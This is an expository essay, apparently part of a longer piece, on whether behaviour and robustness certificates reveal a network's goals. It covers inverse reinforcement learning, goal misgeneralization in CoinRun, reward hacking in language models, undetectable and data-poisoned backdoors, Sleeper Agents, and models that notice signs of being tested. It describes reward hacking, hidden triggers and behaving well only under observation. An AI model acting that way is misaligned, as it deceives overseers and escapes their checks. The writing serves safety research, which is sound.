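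Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Suppose an observer knows everything the agent does in some environment, and so knows its policy, the rule that assigns an action to each situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized the set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and this set always has more than one member.

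A world with two places, left and right, shows how behaviour can leave a goal open. At each step the agent can stay or switch, and it receives reward r_L if it ends the step on the left and r_R if it ends on the right. Each step's reward is weighted 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. The observer sees the agent go right and stay there. This yields r_R at every step, while staying on the left yields r_L, so the observed policy is optimal exactly when r_R ≥ r_L. The reward pairs (r_L, r_R) = (0, 1), (0, 100), (−5, −4) and (0, 0) all satisfy this condition.

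Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that much of this ambiguity is harmless. The pairs (0, 1), (0, 100) and (−5, −4) differ only in scale and starting point, so an agent with any of them would act the same way in every environment. An agent with the pair (0, 0) values nothing and can behave in any way, so observing behaviour can never rule that pair out. Amin and Singh call both problems representational and set them aside.

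They call the other kind of ambiguity experimental, and it appears as soon as the places have contents. Put a coin on the right. One candidate reward pays 1 for being where the coin is, and another pays 1 for being on the right:

| Coin is | Agent is | Pay for "coin" | Pay for "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | left | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | 1 | 1 |
| left | left | 1 | 0 |
| left | right | 0 | 1 |

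As long as the coin stays on the right, only the top two rows occur, and the columns match in those rows. The observer could watch forever without learning which reward the agent has. Moving the coin once would show which it is, because the two rewards then lead to opposite actions.

Amin and Singh describe an agent in a small maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may give a reward, or another square y may also give a small one, which the agent collects whenever it can do so without lengthening its path. Changing the maze's walls can distinguish these possibilities and even show how large y's reward is. In their example, the agent prefers y once x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

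An experimenter who can freely change an agent's surroundings needs few experiments to find its reward. The experimenter first has the agent choose between states in pairs and keeps the winners, which halves the candidates for the best state each time. The same method finds the worst state. Then, for every other state at once, the experimenter offers a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 1,000 states, ten experiments find the best, ten find the worst, and seven more place all the others to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the reward of an optimal agent is in principle quite easy to discover, up to scale and starting point. Amin and Singh themselves think it unrealistic that an experimenter could have this much control. In their simulations on 10-by-10 mazes, where the highest reward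 was 10, the best guess from any single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

### If the agent may be a poor planner

All of this assumes that the agent acts optimally, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) do not assume in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns a reward into a policy, and ask which pairs satisfy p(R) = π for an observed policy π. Every reward appears in some such pair, because there is always a planner that ignores its reward and outputs π. In the two-place world, an agent that goes right when the coin is on the left might want to be on the right and act competently, want the coin but be unable to look left, or hate being on the right and always choose the worst available action.

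Most people would reject the last of these explanations as perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, the natural way to make that judgement precise, does not work. If simplicity is the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward, then "wants nothing, and a fixed rule produces its actions" is nearly as short as a description of the policy itself, and they expect it to be shorter than any account people would find reasonable. Flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so the opposite goal is about as simple as the sensible one. The argument is partly informal because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that favours the reasonable answer. But choosing that language would be an assumption about the agent, and their point is that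 we can infer a goal from observation only by adding some assumption about how the agent plans.

Their subject was human preferences. The designers of a trained network have the advantage of knowing how they trained it and being able to inspect its weights, but inferring its goal from its behaviour still requires an assumption about how it pursues goals. The agent test of Langosco and colleagues needs a formula for how a pursuer of R would move. In their grid, they assumed that it takes the best step most of the time and a random step otherwise, which allowed them to infer a goal from a path.

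### What can be recovered

Later work examined how much of the ambiguity matters. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit several kinds of perfect data. If the observer sees an optimal policy that takes every best action some of the time, all the rewards that fit have the same optimal policies in that environment, so any of them will do for someone who only wants to copy the agent's competence there. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that identifying a unique reward is often unnecessary.

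An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its goal than a perfect one. If an agent picks better actions more often in a known proportion, its error rates show how much better each action is, and most of the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect its choices. In the two-place world, suppose we replace the reward (0, 1) with one that gives 2.8 for moving from left to right, 0.8 for each further step on the right, and −2 for moving back. Going right and staying is still worth 2.8 + 0.8 × 9 = 10 in total, and once the agent is on the right, every course of action is worth 2 less than before. The ranking therefore never changes, even though the new reward seems to favour the trip itself.

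These results hold within one environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of data sources, a small change in how actions lead to outcomes can leave a learned reward unconstrained wherever the change applies. They also note that no guarantee is possible if the new environment has very different reachable states, in which case the result mostly reflects the learning method's inductive biases. The moved coin is a change of this sort. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) resolve the ambiguity for one class of noisy agents, but they need demonstrations in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount rates.

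The theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy in an environment, with no sampling error, whereas a set of certificates covers the policy only on the certified balls. If knowing the whole policy while the coin is on the right isn't enough to identify the goal, proofs about small neighbourhoods of those same situations aren't enough either.

### Agents that learned another goal

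This matters in practice because training does not reliably produce the intended goal, as Langosco and colleagues showed. They trained networks on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The network sees the screen and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the trained agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the network keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal. The reward function contained no error, since it rewarded only the coin.

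Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of the paper's usual 100,000) greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. So two networks can share 98% of their training levels and still end up with different behavioural objectives.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and measured the results. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random, while a simple program that moved right and sometimes jumped, without looking at the screen, got it in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the agent's skill at not dying. In one example, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it.

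They also trained an agent that did better, 71.70%, but it used a proprietary method from the company that two of them work for, so the figure needs independent confirmation. After exploring 50 new levels without any reward, the method proposed two candidate rewards, which corresponded to "get the coin" and "go to the right". The original training had not settled which of the two was the goal, so a person looked at one picture for each and chose.

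Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in mazes. A mouse trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then faced a maze with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem). Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training reward did not settle that because it never had to distinguish them. The researchers therefore call it misgeneralization only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems".

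One of their follow-up tests bears on represented aims. Their training method uses two connected networks, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible there made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had been moving toward the positions the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall, but it went through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic was the component that most resembled a stored goal, yet using it to predict the agent's behaviour would have given the wrong answer, and neither component was tracking the coin. The researchers also say their work doesn't show that any of these agents internally searches for the best outcome, so it doesn't establish a represented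 aim.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how ordinary training can miss the difference between the true goal (go to the cheese) and a proxy (go to the corner). It calls a level distinguishing if an agent pursuing the proxy could do badly there by the true goal. If rewards are scaled so that the total for any level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore produce such an agent, and the loss shows up only when distinguishing levels become common in use.

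This theorem is about what can happen, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that 2% was enough to help a great deal in CoinRun. The team proposes training against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible play. In theory this rules out the failure on the available levels, and in their mazes it made the failure less common but didn't eliminate it. The method requires a correct reward on the distinguishing levels, so somebody still has to know what the agent should do there.

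### Language models

Shah and colleagues found a mild case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten example dialogues in which a model evaluated an expression with two unknown letters, asking the user for each value before answering. Gopher generalized correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples were consistent both with asking for missing values and with asking at least one question before answering. Gopher made the error even though the prompt told it to give the value once all the variables were known.

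Newer evidence mostly concerns a different failure, in which the reward itself is flawed and the system scores well on it but badly on what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned classic safety puzzles into text, each with a visible reward and a hidden one that measures the real objective. Without any training on the puzzles, frontier and mid-sized models scored high on the visible reward and worse on the hidden one. Training on the visible reward widened the gap. Their observation that some apparently safe behaviour came from misunderstanding the puzzle is more relevant here, because an observer who recorded only the safe actions would have credited those models with an aim that played no part in producing them.

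Habits of this kind also seem to carry over to new settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which models trained on harmless examples of gaming a score then gamed scores in new environments, and in some cases misbehaved more broadly. The survey also links reward hacking learned on coding tasks in a production training setting to later sabotage-like actions and cooperation with malicious goals. This link is an association, and a shared aim is only one possible explanation for these behaviours. Still, it suggests that a network's behaviour on one family of inputs can be a poor guide to its behaviour on others, even when the behaviour on the first family looks minor.

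### The coin-seeker and the right-goer

Suppose there are two skilled CoinRun agents, a coin-seeker that goes wherever the coin is and a right-goer that goes to the right-hand end of the level. In training levels the coin is always at the right-hand end, so suppose that the agents choose the same action on every training frame. Suppose also that neither agent's action changes anywhere within a maximum distance of 8/255 of a training frame. A perfect verifier then certifies every training frame for both agents, with the same action each time. Someone given both complete sets of certificates could not tell which set belonged to which agent.

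Let U be the set of all images in all the certified balls. Each certificate is a statement about the agent's actions on U, and the two agents act identically on U, so any such statement that is true of one is true of the other. This applies to more than local robustness. A proof that the agent never jumps into lava on U, or that it acts as a careful player would on every image in U, would hold for both agents.

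The frames that would distinguish the agents lie outside U because they show the coin somewhere else, perhaps on a ledge behind the player. If a coin pixel is (250, 200, 40) in red, green and blue, and the background it covers is (60, 90, 140), the red value alone changes by 190 steps out of 255, while the ball allows at most eight. Other training frames are unlikely to be close either, because any frame with a coin at that spot would also have the end wall beside it, and the wall's pixels would be far off.

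The argument needs only that no certified frame shows the coin away from the wall. Two real networks would never agree this exactly. They would jump at slightly different moments, and a few of their certificates would differ, but differences in the timing of jumps would not show which agent wants the coin. Such a pair is also plausible. Langosco and colleagues got something close to a right-goer by leaving the coin in place, and something closer to a coin-seeker by moving the coin in a small share of levels.

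Another response is to add a distinguishing frame to the list. This works with one run of each network, since the coin-seeker turns back for the coin and the right-goer carries on. A certificate on that frame is useful because it shows that the action doesn't depend on a few steps of pixel noise. But the evidence about the goal came from choosing that frame, and someone had to think of the rival goal first. Langosco and colleagues suspected that their agent might be heading for the wall and not simply to the right, so they built a wall it could pass through. An agent that passes the coin test may be seeking yellow things, as the maze with the gem suggests, and testing that would take a frame with a yellow gem in it.

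Enlarging the balls until they reach the distinguishing frames would make the problem worse. A certificate that stretched from a frame with the coin ahead to a frame with the coin behind would prove that the agent moves the same way in both. Of the two agents, only the right-goer could have such a certificate, because the coin-seeker turns back when the coin is behind it. Training a network to be certifiable at that radius would push it towards ignoring the coin, just as certification at 0.4 forces a network to ignore changes that turn one handwritten digit into another.

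## Inputs outside every certified ball

The coin-seeker and the right-goer act differently only on frames that no certificate covers, and almost every possible input falls outside the certified balls. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, so the possible images fill a cube with 784 dimensions and sides of length 1. The certified ball for a maximum distance of 0.3 is a box with sides of at most 0.6. The box's share of the cube is at most

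0.6^784 ≈ 10^−174

The true share is smaller still, because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1 and can move in only one direction before they leave the cube. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and at 8/255 the box has sides of at most 16/255, which gives

(16/255)^3,072 ≈ 10^−3,694

Certifying more images would still leave almost all of the cube uncovered. Balls around all 60,000 MNIST training images would fill at most 7 × 10^−170 of it, and balls around all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at most 7 × 10^−3,690. Larger balls would cover little more. At a radius of 0.4, where Tramèr and colleagues could turn most digits into other digits by hand, one MNIST ball still fills at most 10^−76 of the cube.

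### Covering the images that matter

The share of the input cube's volume that the certified balls cover may be the wrong measure, though. An image with every pixel chosen at random looks like static, so nearly all of the cube is static, which nobody will ask a digit classifier to read. A fairer test is whether the balls cover the images the network will receive in use.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each test image to the closest training image of a different class. The smallest distance was 0.812 on MNIST and 0.220 on CIFAR-10, many times the radii that people usually certify or attack. But on SVHN, a set of 73,257 house-number photographs, they had to remove three duplicate or noisy images to get a clear gap between classes. *OCCAM* (2024) ran a similar check on Tiny ImageNet and found four duplicates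 with conflicting labels among 40,000 images.

Real images of different classes therefore sit in well-separated regions, and Yang and colleagues prove that this makes accuracy and robustness compatible in principle. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the class of the nearest real image. A real image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If it moves by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its classification doesn't change. This classifier is right on every real image and has a certificate of radius r there. It also assigns a class to every image of static, but the theorem places no condition on which class.

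Whether balls around old images cover a new one depends on how far the new image is from the nearest certified image of any class. Yang and colleagues measured only the distance to other classes, so the separation they found doesn't show coverage. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports that a classifier that gives each MNIST test digit the label of the nearest training digit, again by maximum distance, is right only 21.08% of the time. For the other 79% of test digits, the nearest training digit belongs to a different class, and no training digit of a different class is within 0.812 of any test digit. So about 7,900 of the 10,000 test digits have no training digit within 0.8 of them. Certifying all 60,000 training digits at 0.3 would therefore cover at most 21% of the test digits, which are ordinary handwriting from the same collection.

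These figures don't allow the same deduction for CIFAR-10. An operator can also avoid the problem in one sense by certifying each input as it arrives, which puts every input at the centre of its own ball. But that proof comes too late to show how the network will treat the next input, which is what an operator asking about a system's aims wants to know. The frame with the coin behind the player is also a normal picture from the game, not visual static, and it happened not to occur in training.

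### Two networks with the same certificates

The two-input network from the first section answers A when y = h1 − h2 is positive, and its true certified radius at (1, 0.5) is 0.5. Add a third hidden neuron to it:

h3 = ReLU(x1 − 10)
y = h1 − h2 − 100·h3

Within 0.5 of (1, 0.5), x1 is never more than 1.5, so h3 is zero and the output is the same as before. At (12, 0.5), h1 is 12.5, h2 is 11.5 and h3 is 2. The original output there was 1, and the new output is 1 − 200 = −199, so the answer changes from A to B.

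Most verifiers would issue identical certificates for the two networks. Interval bounds put x1 − 10 between −9 − ε and −9 + ε, which proves that h3 is exactly zero. Linear bounds and branch and bound prove this too. In randomized smoothing with σ = 0.25, the noise would have to fall 36 standard deviations from its mean to activate the new neuron, and the probability of that is below 10^−280.

The exception is a Lipschitz bound, because it caps how steeply the output can change across the whole input space, not just inside the ball. A change far from the ball can therefore affect the certificate. The new neuron raises the layer-by-layer cap under the maximum distance from 4 to 204, and the certified radius at (1, 0.5) falls from 0.25 to about 0.005. However, the cap doesn't limit how far the output can go. If the weight on h3 is −1 instead of −100, the cap rises only to 6, but the answer at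 (12, 0.5) still flips because y falls from 1 to −1.

A similar construction works for any ReLU network f and any finite set of certified balls that leaves some possible input uncovered. Call that input p. Each ball includes its own surface, so p is a positive distance from every ball. Choose a number δ smaller than all of these distances and define

b(x) = ReLU(δ − |x₁ − p₁| − … − |x_d − p_d|)

where d is the number of inputs. A ReLU network can compute b because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The function equals δ at p and is zero wherever the changes to the individual numbers add up to δ or more. Since that sum is never smaller than the maximum distance or the Euclidean distance, b is zero on every certified ball.

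For any class k other than f's answer at p, we can build a network g by adding M·b(x) to f's score for class k, with M large enough that g answers k at p. Because b is zero on every certified ball, g computes exactly the same scores as f there, so every certificate for f also holds for g. Repeating this at a thousand uncovered points gives g any chosen answers at all of them. Interval bounds are enough to prove that b is zero on any certified ball measured by the maximum distance, so a verifier would have little trouble with g.

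So a finite set of certificates doesn't restrict the network's answers at uncovered inputs. This argument shows that g exists, but not that ordinary training would produce it. Someone who trusts the training process can reasonably expect a trained network to behave sensibly a little way outside its certified balls. But that trust has to come from evidence about training, since the certificates are equally consistent with f and g.

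### Confidence far from the data

If a network gave low confidence to unfamiliar inputs, an operator who couldn't get certificates for those inputs could send them to a person. Classifiers usually turn scores into confidences with the softmax function, which raises e to each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that ReLU networks tend to become highly confident on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class's score is a linear formula. An input moved outward from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters a region and never leaves it. From then on each score changes at a constant rate, so the class with the fastest-growing score gains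 a steadily larger lead and its confidence approaches 100%. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have the same slopes in that region, which is nearly always true of a trained network.

The original toy network shows this if class A has score y and class B has score 0. At (1, 0.5), y is 1 and the confidence in A is 73%. At (10, 5), y is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%, although A is no better an answer for that input. Hein and colleagues note that rescaling the scores or refusing to answer below some confidence can't detect such inputs, because the network's confidence on them is so high.

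The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and treat images as a practical problem, which they address by changing the training. Half of each training batch consists of noise images, made by shuffling the pixels of real images or choosing pixels at random and then blurring the result, and training penalizes the network for being confident about them. This alone left high confidence on images close to the noise images, so they added an attack that searches within a maximum distance of 0.3 of each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, and they penalized the confidence there. Networks trained this way became less confident on noise and on photographs from unrelated datasets, with about the same error on the original task.

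This is a real improvement, but it isn't a guarantee. The search covers small neighbourhoods of sampled noise images, which leave out nearly all of the cube, and it can miss the worst point in each neighbourhood. Hein and colleagues prove a guarantee for a different kind of classifier, the radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from the training examples. The network's confidence is split almost evenly between the classes when an input is far from all of those examples. Hein and colleagues call getting a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem.

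### Triggers

A system that goes wrong only on extreme inputs may be tolerable, because those inputs are easy to recognise. Behaviour that depends on a trigger is harder to guard against, because the input can look normal apart from one feature. If someone plants the mechanism on purpose, it is a backdoor. The toy network's third neuron works like a crude backdoor triggered by x1 above 10.

A local certificate at an input x guarantees that a trigger can't change the answer there if adding it changes x by less than the certified radius. But triggers can be large in the distances that certificates use. A white three-by-three patch in the black corner of an MNIST image changes nine of the 784 pixels and hardly affects how a person reads the digit. Yet the patched image is at a Euclidean distance of 3 from the original and a distance of 1 in the maximum norm. No useful MNIST network could be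 certified at a maximum-norm distance of 1, as the grey image showed.

Attackers can plant such a mechanism by poisoning the training data, editing the weights or changing the network's structure, for example by adding a branch that does nothing until the trigger appears (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025). Their paper, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, describes an experiment in which researchers reset every weight and retrained the network on clean ImageNet data. A backdoor in the structure still worked 96.2% of the time, while a standard one in the weights worked less than 2% of the time. Only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch.

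The survey also discusses a scanner that examined 4.47 million versions of publicly shared models and flagged problems in 51,700 models. Some of the problems looked like hidden branches, though nobody has publicly shown that any of them can be activated. Childress and colleagues think formal verification is promising against this threat but is currently limited by the size and complexity of the networks.

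### Backdoors that nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings better tools can't close this gap. The proofs concern a dishonest trainer who keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the network's answer to any input by changing the input slightly.

The broader result applies to every training procedure. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, no efficient program that can only query the network will find even one input on which the backdoored network and the original differ. Finding such an input remains infeasible even with access to the weights, although someone reading the weights might notice that a backdoor is present.

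The stronger result shows how to hide even the backdoor's presence from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It is much narrower, covering only two methods for training networks with a single hidden layer of random features. One version assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, and the other assumes that a problem called planted clique is hard. In both, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

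Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. A sound verifier never certifies a radius at which a slight change flips the answer, so a backdoored network can't fool it. But if a fast verifier often certified honestly trained networks at that radius, anyone could use it to tell them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. For these networks, a fast and sound verifier must therefore return "unknown" nearly every time, even when the network is perfectly robust. This conclusion doesn't apply to a verifier that takes exponential time. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, so it doesn't establish the size at which the difficulty starts.

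Randomized smoothing removes the effect of any trigger much smaller than the noise, without anyone having to find the backdoor. But the user has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger one. They also proved that further training can fail as a remedy, because anyone can rewrite a network with one extra layer so that it behaves the same but gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

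*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger form of undetectability for a different kind of backdoor. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink small differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. Under these conditions, the honest and backdoored versions are statistically close, with a gap of roughly √(m/n). Because this gap is between the probability distributions themselves, even someone with unlimited computing power and a full copy of the weights can't beat chance at telling the versions apart by much more than that.

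With the key, the trainer can turn any input into a different one that gets almost the same output from the network. Nobody else can efficiently produce such a pair, assuming again that lattice problems are hard. This resembles the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues described, which robustness certificates can't expose. It doesn't switch the network to bad conduct.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the lattice-based version of the 2022 backdoor, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the ones the key provides, so the key gives its owner no advantage. In their own backdoor, the key does give an advantage, which grows exponentially with n/m.

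Their demonstration is less conclusive than their theorem. They trained a network on small pictures of clothing with n = 784 and m = 256, and a simple classifier on top reached about 89% accuracy. At those sizes √(m/n) is about 0.57, which is too large to guarantee closeness, and they leave the exact figure for future work. They also concede that the statistical guarantee no longer holds in their smaller experiments, where the backdoor was strongest. They think the backdoor would still be infeasible to detect in practice, but haven't proved it.

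### Backdoors planted through training data

In all these proofs, the attacker controls the random numbers or the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who can only slip bad examples into the training data can't achieve the same secrecy. The network has to use labelled examples to learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

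Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and a secret rule decided which sequences were triggers. In the easy version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models classified new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 positions using secret weights, and both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had partly memorized their training examples but hadn't learned the rule. Sixteen numbers is far too few for real cryptography, so this tests what fine-tuning can learn rather than what any program could compute.

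The argument doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, because it excludes attackers who control the random numbers or write the weights directly. It also excludes attackers who tailor the training inputs to the secret. Its conclusion is about reconstructing the rule, not about detecting or removing a backdoor.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, used poisoned data to plant triggered behaviour in language models, and the behaviour survived later safety training. Kaneko's experiments borrow that paper's fixed reply to a trigger, and his argument implies that a defender with enough labelled examples could have reconstructed the trigger rule in *Sleeper Agents*. A backdoor that survives retraining can therefore still be recoverable.

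The defender's main difficulty is getting the examples, because the defender can't tell from the weights which inputs are triggers. Kaneko assumes that the defender obtains a representative sample of triggers, for instance from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or from investigating an incident. He also ran tests without this assumption, on triggers that require a set of secret phrases to appear together. He used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers and the backdoored model's replies as labels. With one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with the true labels. With three to eight, the defender generally needed about three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

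## Whether a certificate is even weak evidence about goals

Two premises carry the case against reading a goal off a set of certificates:

1. A certificate asserts that a network's answer stays constant on a stated set of inputs.
2. Two networks with different goals can both satisfy every assertion in the set. The coin-seeker and the right-goer do, and anyone can construct other pairs with matching certificates.

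It follows that the set of certificates doesn't entail either goal, as long as it includes no input on which the rivals act differently.

Entailment is also a standard that almost no evidence meets. A thousand safe landings don't entail that an aircraft will land safely tomorrow, but they are still evidence that it will. The premises require only that one rival network exist, however odd or rare, so they leave open whether a certificate should make someone a little more confident that a system has the intended goal.

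### How far a certificate can move a belief

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. For a certificate C:

odds of intended goal after C = odds before C × P(C | intended goal) / P(C | unintended goal)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a training method produces 100 networks with the intended goal and 100 with some other goal, and a verifier certifies 90 of those with the intended goal and 60 of the others. If we pick a network at random and learn that it is certified, the probability that it has the intended goal rises from 50% to 90/150, or 60%. If the verifier certifies 90 of each kind, the probability stays at 50%.

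The probabilities in the formula describe the networks that training tends to produce, so the existence of a matched pair doesn't settle them.

With the same numbers, a missing certificate is more informative than a certificate. The verifier fails on 10 networks with the intended goal and 40 without it, so a failure lowers the probability that a network has the intended goal from 50% to 20%. In practice, many failures are timeouts, which weakens the inference.

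Multiplying the ratio across many certificates is valid only if they are independent. Ten independent certificates with a ratio of 1.5 each would multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the belief from 50% to 98%. But certificates for one network on similar images have common causes, such as the training method, so after the first few, the rest are largely predictable and add little evidence.

The figures 0.9 and 0.6 are invented. Someone could measure real ones by training a few hundred CoinRun agents, some with the coin in a fixed place and some with the coin in varying places, and counting how many of each kind a verifier certifies on the same frames. Coin-seekers might not be certified more often than right-goers, because a right-goer can ignore the coin, and ignoring part of the input makes a network easier to certify. If the chances of certification were 0.6 for coin-seekers and 0.9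 for right-goers, a certificate would lower the belief in the intended goal to 40%.

A certificate also stops being evidence about a network's goal if developers train every network until it passes, because a network will then almost certainly pass whatever its goal. The relevant question becomes whether that training changed which goal the network learned.

### Do robust networks see what people see?

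Research on the features networks use gives one reason to think a certificate might be at least weak evidence about goals. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) separated robust features, which still predict the right class after an attacker makes small changes to an image, from non-robust ones, which predict well only on unaltered images. People generally can't see the non-robust features, but they are real patterns, since the ones networks learned from adversarial examples also predicted labels on new, natural images. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, research groups that had doubted this result later replicated and extended it.

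A certificate is some evidence about whether a network uses robust or non-robust features. In the theoretical model of *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024), a network that relies on non-robust features does well on clean images and fails on perturbed ones. A network that is both accurate and certified is therefore probably using robust features. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that robust training also changes a network's internal representations. Researchers can approximately reconstruct an image from a robust network's representation of it, and can display and alter the image's prominent features.

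An agent that recognises coins by a faint texture might pursue things that no person would call a coin. If robust training makes this kind of recognition less common, a certificate is weak evidence against such goals. But the rival goals in the known cases of goal misgeneralization don't depend on faint textures. The coin and the end wall are both large and easy to see, and the yellow gem's colour and shape are also easy to see, so robust training doesn't favour one goal over the other in either case.

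The evidence that robust networks see as people do is also mixed. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four leading ImageNet classifiers trained against attacks of up to 4/255. The networks had no certificates, so the results concern robust training, not proofs. For each pair of networks, the team searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two classifiers confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

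Each classifier agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority vote of the other people who saw a picture predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. This gap is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it looks. On every picture the two classifiers give opposite answers and a person picks one of them, so the average over the four has to be 50%. The experiment could only have shown that one classifier matched people better than the others, but it found no such classifier.

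The better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 were no closer to people. The pictures are a hard test, because the team searched for cases where robust classifiers make mistakes. The comparison also included no ordinary networks. An earlier experiment by Golan and colleagues, described by Reznik and colleagues, did include them, and when an ordinary network and a robust one disagreed about a small image, people tended to agree with the robust one. Robust training therefore seems to bring a network somewhat closer to human categories but leave it well short of them, which would put the likelihood ratio a little above 1 for aims that depend on recognizing the right categories.

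### Signs of being tested

A certificate could also bear on goals if it covered a relevant cue, such as a sign of testing. A system with an unintended aim might behave well only when it detects such signs. Let f(c) be its action in context c, and f(c + s) its action in the same context with a sign s of testing added. A proof that f(c + s) = f(c) for every c in a stated set would rule out one way the system could behave differently when tested.

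If s is a fixed phrase and the contexts form a short list, no proof is needed, because running the network on each context with and without s shows whether s changes the output (provided that its outputs aren't random). A proof is useful when the sign can take more forms than anyone can test, such as any wording in any position. Verifiers are far from being able to produce such a proof for a large language model.

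Suppose three in ten systems with the wrong aim would rely on this sign, and no system with the right aim would. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.7, and the certificate raises the probability that a system has the right aim from 50% to 59%. The other seven in ten systems with the wrong aim use some other sign, behave badly whether or not anyone is watching, or have no occasion to misbehave in the listed contexts.

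Signs of testing appear to be numerous and hard to list. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates the numbers inside a language model into text. One copy of the model writes a description of its internal state, a second copy tries to rebuild the state from the description, and training rewards descriptions that allow a close match. In a test of whether Claude models take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed suspicion of a test 16% of the time, although the models never mentioned it in their output. The rate was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% in real conversations. The tool sometimes invents details, so these percentages are rough.

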